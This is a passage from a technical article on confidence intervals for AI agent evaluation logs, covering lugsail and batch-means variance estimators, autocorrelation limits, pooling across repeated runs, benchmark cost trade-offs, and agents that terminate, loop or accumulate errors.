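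The differences at 500 and 1,000 points are about the size of the simulation error, roughly one percentage point for each rate. However, Kurtz-Garcia and Flegal repeated the test with four types of regression error, including some with changing variance and some with heavier tails. At a rho of 0.9, their procedure had a lower error rate than the classical method for all four types at all three lengths.

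The classical method did better when correlation was weak. At a rho of 0.25, its error rate was lower than the new procedure's in all twelve combinations, typically by about one percentage point. In one combination, however, its rate fell to 3.9%, which was further from the target than the new procedure's 4.8%. At 0.5 neither method had a clear advantage, and at 0.75 the new procedure did better in ten of the twelve combinations.

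These values of rho don't translate directly to an evaluation log. Both the errors and the explanatory variables had a rho of 0.9, and the test depends on the average of their products. The product of two independent series that each have an autocorrelation of 0.9 has an autocorrelation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Its long-run variance is therefore 9.5 times its ordinary variance, compared with 19 times in a log whose scores have a rho of 0.9. But products of normal variables have heavier tails than the variables themselves, which makes the regression test harder.

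Another of their simulations is closer to an evaluation, because it tests a single average from 500 points with a rho of 0.75. In that simulation, the zero lugsail with fixed-smoothing critical values had an error rate of almost exactly 5%, but the test lost some power, meaning it was less likely to detect a real difference.

### A limit on all of these methods

No choice of window or batch size can guarantee coverage if the correlation may be arbitrarily strong. *On Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests* (Preinerstorfer and Pötscher, 2013) proves this for a large class of tests. The size of a test is its highest probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, taken over every process that the evaluator considers possible. For tests of an average, the size is 1, so the lowest possible coverage of the matching confidence interval is zero.

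The proof for an average is short. Suppose the scores follow a stationary, normal first-order autoregression, and keep the variance of a single score fixed while rho approaches 1:

1. The scores in one log become nearly identical, so their average varies from log to log almost as much as a single score does.
2. The deviations from the log's own average shrink towards zero.
3. The variance estimate uses only those deviations, so it shrinks towards zero too.
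4. The error of the average, divided by its estimated standard error, grows without limit and exceeds any fixed critical value.

The over lugsail with batches of 30 and 10 shows the same collapse in a log of 900 results. Below, the variances are multiples of the variance of one score, and the coverage of a nominal 95% interval ignores the noise in the estimate:

| rho | Expected estimate | True value | Coverage |
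|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 95% |
| 0.98 | 36.4 | 93.6 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 36.3 | 177 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 12.0 | 681 | 21% |

When the autocorrelation rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the true variance almost quadruples, but the estimated variance falls by two thirds. An evaluator could easily conclude that the log with the higher autocorrelation gives the more precise result.

The theorem has three main conditions. The possible processes must include first-order autoregressions with rho arbitrarily close to 1. The estimator must use fixed weights that satisfy a positivity condition, which the Bartlett window does. The critical value must be finite but can be as large as the evaluator likes, so fixed-smoothing critical values don't help. Preinerstorfer and Pötscher also explain how more general results cover bandwidths chosen from the data and flat-top windows, which can give negative estimates.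 The four steps above also apply to the over lugsail, because it is a sum of products of deviations from the average.

This is consistent with the theory that justifies lugsail intervals. For any fixed rho below 1, coverage approaches the stated level as the log grows, but no single log length is enough for every such rho.

Preinerstorfer and Pötscher consider two remedies. One is to add artificial variables to the regression: a constant and a series that alternates between −1 and 1. These absorb the patterns that cause the collapse, and a suitable critical value can then control the test's size, at least for first-order autoregressions. This works for many regression coefficients but not for an average, because the average is the coefficient of the constant.

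The other way is to assume that rho stays below some limit. The size is then less than 1, but it stays close to 1 unless the limit is low enough for the log's length. Preinerstorfer and Pötscher call such assumptions "unnatural and untenable" in econometrics, where correlations near 1 are common. An evaluator may have better grounds for assuming a limit, for example if the software resets the agent's workspace every 50 jobs.

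A larger critical value can restore coverage if the evaluator can put an upper limit on rho and accepts wider intervals. *Controlling the Size of Autocorrelation Robust Tests* (2016) studies when this is possible. In the 900-result log, suppose the evaluator can rule out a rho above 0.98. At 0.98, the over lugsail standard error is 0.62 of its proper size, so the critical value has to rise from 1.96 to at least 3.1. If rho is actually 0.9, the interval then extends 22 points on either side of the average instead of 14.

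### Rival methods on the same log

The lugsail's advantage depends on the method it is compared with. Plain batch means with short batches and a multiplier of 1.96 is a weak baseline, and several other methods would make a fairer comparison.

Fixed-b tests use an ordinary Bartlett window with a large b and fixed-smoothing critical values. Preinerstorfer and Pötscher report that in simulations these tests still reject true hypotheses too often, though less often than classical tests, and that this improvement often comes with lower power.

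**Cosine-series estimators** compare the log with K slow waves. For each j from 1 to K, compute

A_j = √(2/n) × Σ score_t × cos(πj(t − ½)/n),

where t is the position in the log. The estimate of the long-run variance is the average of the K values of A_j². Each wave sums to zero over the log, so the average score drops out. If the waves are slow compared with the range of the correlation, the A_j are nearly independent and each has a variance close to the long-run variance. That is why the ordinary t distribution with K degrees of freedom supplies the critical value.

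The block bootstrap resamples whole blocks of consecutive scores and measures how much the average varies across resamples. With non-overlapping blocks, its variance estimate is exactly the batch means estimate times (a − 1)/a, where a is the number of blocks, so it is biased downward slightly more than batch means.

**A fitted autoregression** replaces the window with a model. The first-order version needs only the sample variance and the estimated rho.

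The next table applies these methods to a log of 900 normally distributed scores with the same autocovariances as the pass/fail log with rho = 0.9. The figures are calculated rather than simulated, using each estimator's expected value and a chi-squared approximation to its noise. If the evaluator knew the true standard error, a 95% interval would extend 13.9 points on either side of the estimate.

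| Method | Multiplier | Typical half-width | Approximate coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block bootstrap, 30 blocks of 30 | 1.96 | 11.4 points | 88% |
| Batch means, 30 batches of 30 | 2.05 | 12.1 points | 90% |
| Fitted first-order autoregression | 1.96 | 13.7 points | 93% |
| Fixed-b Bartlett window, b = 73 | 2.20 | 13.9 points | 93% |
| 16 cosines | 2.12 | 14.4 points | 94% |
| Batch means, 10 batches of 90 | 2.26 | 15.1 points | 94% |
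| Zero lugsail, batches of 30 and 15 | 2.18 | 14.6 points | 95% |
| Over lugsail, batches of 30 and 10 | 2.23 | 15.9 points | 96% |

The lugsail intervals come closest to their stated coverage, but only by a percentage point or two over methods that also use long windows and suitable critical values. Plain batch means does nearly as well with ten long batches and a t critical value, although the width of its interval varies more from log to log. The lugsail multipliers are slightly larger than this log needs, because they are calculated for independent scores, where the lugsail estimate is noisier relative to its size than it is here.

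The ranking changes when the correlation is stronger than expected. With rho at 0.98 and the other settings unchanged, coverage is roughly 80% for the over lugsail, 82% for the 16 cosines and 86% for the ten long batches.

The fitted autoregression does well here because the model is exactly right. A first-order model would do much worse if half of the variance in the scores came from the difficulty of each job, independent from job to job, and half from a slowly changing workspace with an autocorrelation of 0.98. The overall rho would then be only 0.49, and the model would give a standard error about a quarter of the correct size, while the over lugsail with batches of 30 and 10 would give one 63% of the correct size. A higher-order model could do much better, if the log is long enough for an analyst to see that one is needed.

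Difference-based estimators use differences between scores, which removes slow changes in the average. Kurtz-Garcia and Flegal included one in their test of averages with 500 points. It needed no bandwidth and had the best power, but with a rho of 0.75 its error rate was further from 5% than those of the other methods at their recommended bandwidths. The gap widened when they tested four averages together. The difference-based estimator is therefore a poor substitute for the lugsail on a strongly correlated log, though its resistance to trends could be useful for other reasons.

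### Training sequences that are not stationary

The lugsail estimator has also been useful on one kind of non-stationary sequence, the parameter values produced by stochastic gradient descent. This method fits a model by adjusting its parameters slightly after each data point. The averaged version uses the average of all the successive values as its final estimate. These values are correlated because each one starts from the last. The adjustments shrink over time, so later values move less and stay correlated for longer.

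The usual theory for batch means doesn't cover such a sequence. *On the Utility of Equal Batch Sizes for Inference* proves separately that both the plain and the lugsail estimates converge to the right value. The proof requires a smooth, strongly convex loss function, which rules out most neural networks. If the step size shrinks like n^(−α), with α between ½ and 1, the batches must also grow faster than n^α, because the correlation lasts longer as the steps get smaller.

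The evidence that the lugsail reduces the leading bias comes from a simple model and from simulations. In linear regressions with 5 and 20 parameters and up to 5 million data points, the lugsail version had better joint coverage than both plain equal batches and an earlier method with growing batches. The proof doesn't show that the lugsail removes the leading bias, because no exact general formula for that bias is known.

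*Scalable Statistical Inference in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a follow-up from August 2026, builds simultaneous intervals for all the parameters in models with 20 to 50 of them. The lugsail improved coverage when there were at least twice as many batches as parameters. When there were fewer batches than parameters, plain batch means was the better choice, because the lugsail merges neighbouring batches and so halves their number. For a single parameter, the paper proves that plain batch means leads to a t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of batches. The simultaneous intervals use the same degrees of freedom for the lugsail, although its variance estimate is noisier.

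These results don't justify using a lugsail interval on an agent whose performance drifts. In gradient descent, the user sets how quickly the steps shrink, and the proof relies on that schedule. An agent that learns from its mistakes or slowly fills its disk follows no known schedule, and its performance may have no fixed average for the interval to contain.

### Pass/fail scores and real agents

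None of these simulations used pass/fail scores or logs from a real agent, and the shortest series had 200 points. Coverage can differ a lot between normally distributed scores and pass/fail scores, especially when the pass rate is close to 0 or 1.

Suppose an agent passes 99% of its jobs in the long run, with a rho of 0.9. After a pass, the chance that the next job fails is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The probability of no failures in 900 jobs is 0.99 × 0.999^899, or about 40%. Every batch average is then 1, so any batch means or lugsail variance estimate is zero and the interval contains only 100%. A nominal 95% interval therefore has coverage of at most 60%, whatever b, r and c the evaluator chooses.

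The problem is milder when the pass rate is less extreme. At 95%, a log of 900 results contains only about four stretches of failures. If a log contains only two, its average is too high and its standard error is probably too low. Most intervals that miss the true pass rate will therefore lie entirely above it, making the agent look more reliable than it is.

The 60% pass rate in the original example is far safer, as long as the log contains enough stretches of passes and failures. But with a rho of 0.999, about 65% of logs of 900 results would contain only passes or only failures.

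An evaluator can check coverage for a particular case by simulating a two-state chain with the pass rate and rho estimated from the log. The evaluator generates 2,000 artificial logs of the same length, computes the interval for each, and counts how many intervals contain the pass rate used in the simulation. If coverage is near 95%, this estimate of it has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Short logs tend to underestimate rho, so repeating the simulation with a higher rho is also useful.

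Testing coverage on real agent data would need a much longer log. For example, an evaluator could record 90,000 results under stable conditions, treat their average as the true value, cut the log into 100 pieces of 900, and compute an interval from each piece. The share of intervals that contain the overall average would estimate the coverage to within a few percentage points, without assuming that the agent behaves like a Markov chain.

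## Combining several long runs

An evaluator with several long runs of the same agent can estimate the standard error from how much the run averages differ. With ten runs, this estimate is good and doesn't require choosing a batch size or lag window. With two or three, the resulting interval is usually too wide to be useful, so a lugsail estimate computed within each run is still worth having.

### Slow changes and permanent differences

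Suppose the agent from the 900-result log completes ten independent runs of 900 jobs each. Within a run, the results are correlated as before, with rho at 0.9. Each run also has its own fixed underlying pass rate, and these rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around 60%.

Permanent differences between runs can arise early, as they did on a small scale in the repeated SWE-bench runs of Bjarnason and colleagues. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results, reports four long runs on each of six of its benchmarks. On Mars-Bench, where a stronger base model produced most of the gain, the four improvements were between 44.3% and 47.6%. On PFDelta, the gain depended on finding a non-obvious training objective, and the agent found it in only two of the four runs.

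The hardware can also differ between runs. When Anthropic varied the memory available to an agent on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. If each long run uses a different machine, an effect like this lasts for the whole run.

For m runs of n results each, the variance of the grand mean (the average of all the run averages) is

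Var(grand mean) = σ_run²/m + (long-run variance)/(mn),

where σ_run is the standard deviation of the underlying pass rates. In the example, the permanent differences contribute 0.05²/10 = 0.00025 and the variation within runs contributes about 0.00050. The true standard error is √0.00075, or 2.7 points. Averaging the within-run variance estimates misses the first term, so even a perfect within-run estimator would give 2.2 points.

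### Pooling around the grand mean

Gupta and Vats (2020), in *Estimating Monte Carlo variance from multiple Markov chains*, pool the batches from all the runs. With a batches of b results in each run, their replicated batch means estimator is

pooled estimate(b) = b/(am − 1) × Σ (batch average − grand mean)²,

summed over all am batches. An evaluator can compute it by joining the logs end to end and using the ordinary batch means formula, provided that b divides the length of each run. The lugsail version combines the pooled estimates at b and b/r in the usual way.

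The only change from the within-run estimate is the centre. If one run's average is well below another's, measuring each batch from its own run's average hides that disagreement. Gupta and Vats show that the pooled estimate splits into two parts:

[m(a − 1)/(am − 1)] × average within-run estimate + [n/(am − 1)] × Σ (run average − grand mean)².

Agarwal and Vats (2020), in *Globally-centered autocovariances in MCMC*, do the same for lag windows. For each run they compute

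R̂(k) = (1/n) × Σ (score − grand mean) × (score k places later − grand mean),

average it over the runs, and apply the lag window to the result. If the runs share one underlying average, this divides the centring loss described earlier by about m. Their consistency theorem allows weights above 1, so it covers lugsail windows too.

Both papers tested 95% joint regions for two averages, with 1,000 repetitions. Gupta and Vats used the over lugsail throughout, while Agarwal and Vats used a plain Bartlett window. With five chains, the coverage was:

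| Simulation | Draws per chain | Centred on each chain's average | Centred on the grand mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sampler, normal target (Gupta and Vats) | 100 | 70% | 93% |
| Same sampler | 10,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Narrow, curved target (Gupta and Vats) | 5,000 | 20% | 80% |
| Same target | 100,000 | 89% | 91% |
| Slow autoregression (Agarwal and Vats) | 1,000 | 71% | 96% |
| Target with two separate peaks (Agarwal and Vats) | 5,000 | 40% | 64% |
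| Same target | 100,000 | 88% | 90% |

Pooling helped most when the chains were too short to explore their target. It made almost no difference for fast-mixing chains, so there is little downside to using it. But when the target had two separate peaks, coverage remained poor for a long time.

Evaluators should expect smaller gains. These simulations started the chains at widely separated points, so slow chains disagreed from the beginning, but agent runs usually start from identical clean environments. If rho were 0.999 and the first job always passed, runs of 900 results would average 86% rather than 60%. All ten runs would share this error, so evaluators couldn't detect it by pooling the runs or by looking at the spread of their averages.

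The effect of pooling also depends on the batch size. With batches of 30 in the example, and ignoring the permanent differences, pooling raises the expected batch means estimate only from 13.1 to 13.2 (in units of 0.24, as before), while the true value is 18.8. If rho is 0.98, pooling raises the expected over lugsail estimate from 36 to 40, while the true value is 94. Gupta and Vats used longer batches for their slow chains, which gives the disagreement between chains more weight.

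### Why pooling misses permanent differences

A permanent difference between runs shifts every batch average in a run by the same amount. Unlike ordinary fluctuations, these shifts don't average out as batches get longer, so multiplying the variance of the batch averages by b gives them too little weight. On the scale of the long-run variance, σ_run² should have a weight of n, which is 900 in the example, but batches of 30 give it a weight of only about 30 (27 after centring on the grand mean).

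The lag window has the same limitation. A permanent difference adds the same amount to the autocovariance at every lag up to 899. The weights of a Bartlett window with b = 30 add up to 30, so the window captures only a thirtieth of the required amount. The over lugsail raises the total weight to 50, which is still far too low.

The expected variance estimates give these standard errors for the grand mean of the ten runs:

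| Method | No permanent differences | Permanent differences of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Within-run batch means, b = 30 | 1.87 points | 1.87 points |
| Pooled batch means, b = 30 | 1.88 | 1.90 |
| Within-run over lugsail, b = 30 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Pooled over lugsail, b = 30 | 2.26 | 2.29 |
| Pooled batch means, b = 300 | 2.21 | 2.38 |
| Spread of the ten run averages | 2.24 | 2.74 |
| True value | 2.24 | 2.74 |

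The spread of the run averages is a pooled batch means estimate with each whole run as one batch. The batch size b is then 900, and the permanent differences between runs get their full weight.

Longer runs reduce the coverage of intervals from the within-run methods. With ten runs of 900 results, a 95% interval from the within-run over lugsail estimator has about 89% coverage. If each run had 9,000 results, the within-run standard error would fall to 0.7 points but the true standard error would fall only to 1.7, so coverage would drop to about 58%.

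### The spread of the run averages

The standard error is the standard deviation of the m run averages divided by √m. This is the same calculation as the simpler version of the clustered standard error, with runs in place of tasks.

For ten runs, a 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.26, from the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. In the example, the interval extends about 6.2 points on either side of the grand mean. The method requires independent runs with roughly normal averages, but not stationarity or mixing within a run. It estimates the expected average of a run with this length and starting point.

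Gupta and Vats call this the naive estimator and argue against it because it stays noisy however long the runs are. In their simulations with fast-mixing chains, its 95% regions had coverage of about 75% with five chains and 87% with ten. But that is almost exactly the coverage expected when the critical value treats the estimated covariance matrix as known. A critical value from Hotelling's T² distribution (the counterpart of the t distribution for several averages) accounts for the noise by widening the regions, which would restore coverage to 95% if the run averages are normally distributed.

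With ten runs, using the spread of the run means widens the interval only slightly. If there were no permanent differences between runs, this interval would extend 5.1 points on either side, compared with 4.5 for the within-run over-lugsail estimator.

With ten runs, a test for permanent differences is too weak to justify using the narrower interval when it finds none. Even if the evaluator knew the within-run variance exactly, a test at the 5% level would detect differences of 5 points only about a quarter of the time.

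When comparing two agents, matching their runs can remove some of the differences that don't come from the agents themselves. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of how agents maintain their memory, runs both versions on the same machine with the same random seed, computes t intervals across seeds, and bases no claim on a single run.

### More runs or longer runs

Splitting a fixed total number of results among more runs reduces σ_run²/m and leaves the rest of the variance almost unchanged. In the example, 90,000 results give a standard error of 1.7 points when split into ten runs of 9,000, and 0.9 points when split into a hundred runs of 900.

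One reason to avoid very short runs is that the clean start biases the grand mean. If 300 runs of 30 results all began with a guaranteed pass, the grand mean would overestimate the long-run pass rate by about 13 percentage points, while its standard error would be only about 2 points. With runs of 900 results, the overestimate would be 0.4 points.

The other is the cost of starting a run. If setup costs as much as S further results, the run length that gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget is

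n = √(S × long-run variance / σ_run²).

When setup takes as much of the budget as 100 jobs, the formula gives about 430 results per run in the example. Runs should be longer when the permanent differences between them are smaller, and the formula sets no upper limit when there are none.

A reasonable rule is to make each run long enough for its starting conditions to stop mattering, then use the rest of the budget for more runs. Fewer, longer runs are better when each run takes a lot of setup or when the question is about how the agent behaves late in a run.

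### Vending-Bench

Some benchmarks fix the length of a run, so the only way to collect more data is to do more runs. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500, and its score is the final bank balance. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the leaderboard averages five runs per model.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515 ± $1,074, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 ± $2,094. Andon Labs doesn't say whether the figure after ± is a standard deviation or a standard error. A 95% interval for Astra's lead is about $1,800 to $6,900 if it is the standard deviation of the five runs, but about −$1,400 to $10,100 if it is a standard error, in which case the lead could be due to chance.

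The figures after ± also vary widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged $7,343 ± $373, and its spread is less than a fifth of Opus 5's. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. For normally distributed scores, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

A lugsail estimate from one run's daily profits would be hard to justify here, because the average daily profit probably changes over the year as the agent finds suppliers and builds up stock. Using the spread between runs avoids this problem, but with five runs the t interval relies heavily on normality. Normality is doubtful if a few runs collapse, as happened with every model tested on the original version of the benchmark (Petersson, 2025, *Vending-Bench*).

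There are so few runs because each one is expensive. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), one simulated year costs $104 in API fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Halving a standard error takes four times as many runs, so going from five Astra runs to twenty would cost about $12,000 more.

### When only one to three runs are affordable

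The spread between runs quickly becomes less useful as the number of runs falls. In repeated training runs on *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, the half-width of the 95% interval, averaged over tasks, was 22% of the mean score with five runs, 40% with three and about 90% with two.

For the example with permanent differences of 5 points, typical 95% intervals extend this far on either side of the average:

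| Runs of 900 results | From the spread of run averages | From the within-run over lugsail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | 15.9 points |
| 2 | 78 points | 10.5 |
| 3 | 22 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 10.8 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 4.5 |

The intervals computed from the spread have close to 95% coverage at every number of runs. The lugsail intervals have about 90% coverage in this example, and their coverage would be lower if the permanent differences were larger or the runs were longer.

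With four or more runs, the spread is therefore the safer choice. With two or three, an evaluator can use the pooled over-lugsail estimator, which includes a little of the disagreement between runs. With a single run, no method can detect a permanent difference. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) acknowledges the same limit. For models it evaluated only once, it bases error bars only on the number of tasks, because one evaluation can't show how much repeated evaluations would differ.

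If earlier experiments with a similar agent suggest a value for σ_run, the evaluator can add it to the within-run result:

standard error = √(lugsail standard error² + σ_run²/m).

For three runs in the example, this raises the standard error from 4.1 to 5.0 points, and the 95% interval is about ±10 points instead of ±22. The narrower interval depends on the assumed σ_run, so the evaluator should report that value and show how the interval changes for larger ones. Without a credible value, the lugsail interval describes only the variation within these particular runs, and the evaluator should label it that way.

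## Agent runs that end, get stuck or keep changing

Even an interval meant to describe only one run depends on stationarity, fast enough mixing and finite moments, and each of these can fail within a trajectory. A run stops when the agent succeeds or gives up, so its length depends on its result. An agent can enter a loop and never leave it, or its behavior can change as its context, memory and workspace fill up. In the worst cases, the lugsail standard error is far too small and the log contains no sign of the problem.

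### Runs that end

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) models an agent run as an absorbing Markov chain. The agent moves among temporary states, such as planning or reading a tool's output, until it reaches success or failure, which it can't leave. A chain like this has no useful long-run average because every run eventually ends.

Differences in run length matter when the evaluator computes a score per step, such as the share of tool calls that return an error, but not when each run is scored once as a pass or a fail. Suppose an agent makes 50 independent runs. Thirty succeed after 20 tool calls, one of which returns an error. The other 20 give up after 100 calls, 50 of which return errors. In total, 1,030 of the 2,600 calls return errors, or 39.6%. Averaging the 50 runs' own error rates gives only 23%, because short runs then count as much as long ones. The evaluator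 has to decide whether to report the error rate across all calls or the average error rate per run.

The first figure is a ratio of two random totals, g = ΣS_r / ΣN_r, where S_r is the total score of run r and N_r is its number of steps. It estimates μ, the expected total score of a run divided by its expected length. The standard error of g comes from treating each whole run as one independent cycle.

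1. By the definition of μ, the difference D_r = S_r − μN_r has an expected value of zero.
2. The error of the estimate is g − μ = ΣD_r / ΣN_r.
3. The runs are independent, so the variance of ΣD_r is the sum of the runs' variances. With many runs, ΣN_r is close to its expected value, so nearly all of the error comes from the numerator.
4. Replacing the unknown μ with g gives

standard error = √[ Σ (S_r − g × N_r)² ] / ΣN_r.

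In the example, each successful run has 6.9 fewer errors than expected for its length, and each failed run has 10.4 more. The standard error is √(30 × 6.9² + 20 × 10.4²) / 2,600, or 2.3 points, compared with 1.0 points from the formula for independent data.

Jones, Haran and colleagues (2005), in *Fixed-Width Output Analysis for Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, use an equivalent formula for simulations that occasionally start afresh, with each restart beginning a new cycle. The formula requires only that the cycles are independent and that their lengths and totals have finite variances, so there is no need to choose a batch size or assume stationarity within a cycle. With runs as the groups, it is another form of the clustered standard error described earlier. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, recommend the same approach for online experiments at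 Microsoft, because the simple design-effect formula assumes groups of equal size.

The ratio also has a small bias of about [g × Var(N) − Cov(S, N)] / (R × N̄²), where R is the number of runs and N̄ is their average length. In the example, the bias is −0.25 points, which is negligible next to a standard error of 2.3. To remove the bias, an evaluator should subtract it from the ratio. The algorithm that Deng and colleagues print adds it instead, which appears to be a sign error.

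In simulations of ratios between two independent groups, 95% intervals without the bias correction covered the true ratio 93.2% to 94.2% of the time with 20 observations per group, and 94.5% to 95.1% of the time with 50. Run lengths can be much more skewed than the simulated data, so 20 runs may be too few.

Fixing the number of runs in advance is safest. If the evaluator stops after a fixed number of steps instead, the step budget will probably end during a long run. In the example, failed runs make up 40% of runs but 77% of steps, so the unfinished run would be a failing one about 77% of the time. Discarding it would make the agent look better than it is, so the evaluator should let it finish. *Regenerative Rejection Sampling* (2026) also warns that in short simulations of fixed length, the estimate and its estimated variance are strongly correlated, which lowers coverage.

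Run lengths are also the quantity most likely to violate the assumption of finite moments. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports that a scan of 6,549 agent projects found 68 confirmed cases in which software could call a model or tool indefinitely because nothing capped the number of repeats. If 49 runs take 50 steps each and one takes 10,000, that one run contributes 80% of all the steps, so the per-step score mostly reflects that run. A step limit makes every moment of the run length finite. A run that reaches the limit then counts as a complete cycle, but the result applies only to agents with that limit.

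### Runs that get stuck

Agents often repeat themselves without making progress. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) asked models to get from one Wikipedia page to another by choosing links, within 30 steps. On the hardest games, Gemini 3 returned to a page it had already visited in 86% of them. It won only 10% of the games in which it did so, but all of the others. The researchers read a sample of its reasoning and found that it had nearly always recognised the repetition, yet it often kept switching between the same pages until it ran out of steps.

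One cause is that models tend to copy what is already in their context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that after a tool call fails, a small model's most likely next action is often to repeat it.

An agent that repeats itself can still recover. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated if the agent has already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. By this measure, one agent repeated itself in 44 of 134 household tasks and still completed 14 of the 44. On map-reading tasks, it completed only 3 of the 64 in which it repeated itself. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, followed 1,403 errors by agents that use computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps, and the other 678 lasted until the recording ended.

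Temporary loops only strengthen the correlation in a log, which the lugsail estimator can handle if the log is long enough. With permanent loops, there is no valid quantity for it to estimate. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of entering a permanent loop, and scores 1 on every step before the loop and 0 from then on. It works for 99 steps on average, so its expected score over a 1,000-step run is 9.9%. The standard deviation of the number of working steps is about equal to the mean, so the standard deviation of scores between runs is also nearly 10 percentage points.

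The over lugsail with batches of 30 and 10 gives very different answers from one run to the next:

| Working steps before the loop | Average score | Lugsail standard error | 95% interval (multiplier 2.23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 points | −1% to 3% |
| 100 | 10% | 6.5 points | −5% to 25% |
| 300 | 30% | 10.5 points | 7% to 53% |

The intervals contain 9.9% in about 74% of runs. The runs that get stuck early are the most misleading because they have the lowest scores and the smallest standard errors.

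A better batch size wouldn't fix this, because the log contains only one informative event, the moment when the agent got stuck. A run that got stuck after 100 steps could come from an agent with a 1% risk per step, or from one that always gets stuck at step 100 because its context is full. The logs would be identical, so no calculation on a single log can distinguish the two agents, even though the first agent's scores vary by 10 points between runs and the second's don't vary at all.

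The theory doesn't help much either, because the only stationary state of this process is being stuck. Its long-run average and long-run variance are both zero, and neither describes the 1,000 steps the evaluator cares about.

A long constant stretch that reaches the end of the log is a sign that the agent is stuck, especially if it keeps taking the same actions. The evaluator then needs several runs. With ten runs, a t interval based on the spread of the run averages has coverage of about 90% here, which is a little low because the number of working steps is so skewed.

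It also helps to report the score while the agent is working separately from the average number of steps before it gets stuck. If the chance of getting stuck is the same at every step, that average has a nearly exact confidence interval. Twice the total number of working steps, divided by the true average per run, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per run. If ten runs all get stuck, after 99 steps on average, the 95% interval for the true average is 58 to 206 steps.

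### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

That interval assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing at each step. Several researchers have tried to check this assumption with data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR plots an agent's success rate against the time a human needs for each task. The success rate falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard would imply. Some analysts interpret this as a sign that the hazard declines as the agent works.

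*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't support this conclusion. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the long tasks that agents complete tend to be the easy ones. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce exactly the same curve.

Repeated runs contain more information. In Zhao's main model, the chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes is

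p = exp[ −Z × (t/s)^k ],

where Z is the unknown difficulty of the task, s sets the time scale, and k is 1 for a constant hazard, above 1 for a rising one and below 1 for a falling one. If two runs of the task are independent, the chance that both succeed is p², which doubles the exponent. Multiplying the length t by 2^(1/k) has the same effect. The curve for two successes is therefore the single-run curve with every length stretched by 2^(1/k). If the hazard is constant, two runs both complete one-hour tasks as often as a single run completes two-hour tasks. If k is 2, the matching length is only 1.4 hours.

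Correlated runs distort this comparison. If runs share a server fault or make nearly identical choices, they succeed and fail together more often than the task's difficulty explains. Two successes then become more common, so the stretch looks smaller and the hazard seems to rise more than it does. In one of Zhao's calculations, the true k is 2, and an extra correlation of 0.1 between runs raises the estimate to about 2.7. Comparing only runs that started at different times removes the correlation caused by a shared batch, but not correlation from causes that persist across batches.

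Using such pairs, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling hazard for all five leading models in METR's first data release, and for three of five in the second. But when the second release was restricted to tasks that people had been timed on, there was no such evidence for any of its ten leading models. The results also depend on the prefix assumption, which is that a one-hour task is equivalent to the first hour of a longer one. Without that assumption, the same data could mean that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people.

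Zhao suggests running the same task repeatedly at several lengths to settle the question. Until someone does, it is safer to base an interval on the spread between runs than to assume a constant hazard, and it is better to start the runs at different times than all at once.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A trajectory can also change because the agent reads its own earlier work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Each step was easy, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first. But within 15 turns, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% for Qwen3-32B, the best open model they tested on this task.

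To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but got worse when the history contained errors. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

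Reasoning models are now standard, so this form of the effect may matter less than it did in 2025. But mistakes also persist outside the model's context. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents after they had saved a wrong value and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the correct value but left the wrong one in place, the new agent got 44% of the remaining items right, compared with 50% with the original history. With a note that pointed out the mistake, it got 66% right, compared with 51% with a neutral note. Clearing an agent's history therefore doesn't start a new independent cycle unless the environment is also restored.

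The same log can be stationary for one score and not for another. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time, number each one and flag duplicates. In 20 runs the model made no counting errors, but it made errors with duplicates on about 0.2% of steps in the first half and 1.1% in the second. The test design caused part of this increase, because duplicates of much earlier records could appear only late in a run.

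Serval then added 10 to the model's count partway through. In all 20 runs, the count was still wrong by 10 when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. With a reminder of the correct count before each message, the model corrected itself within two steps. A counting score would therefore barely vary in an undisturbed run and barely recover after a single disturbance.

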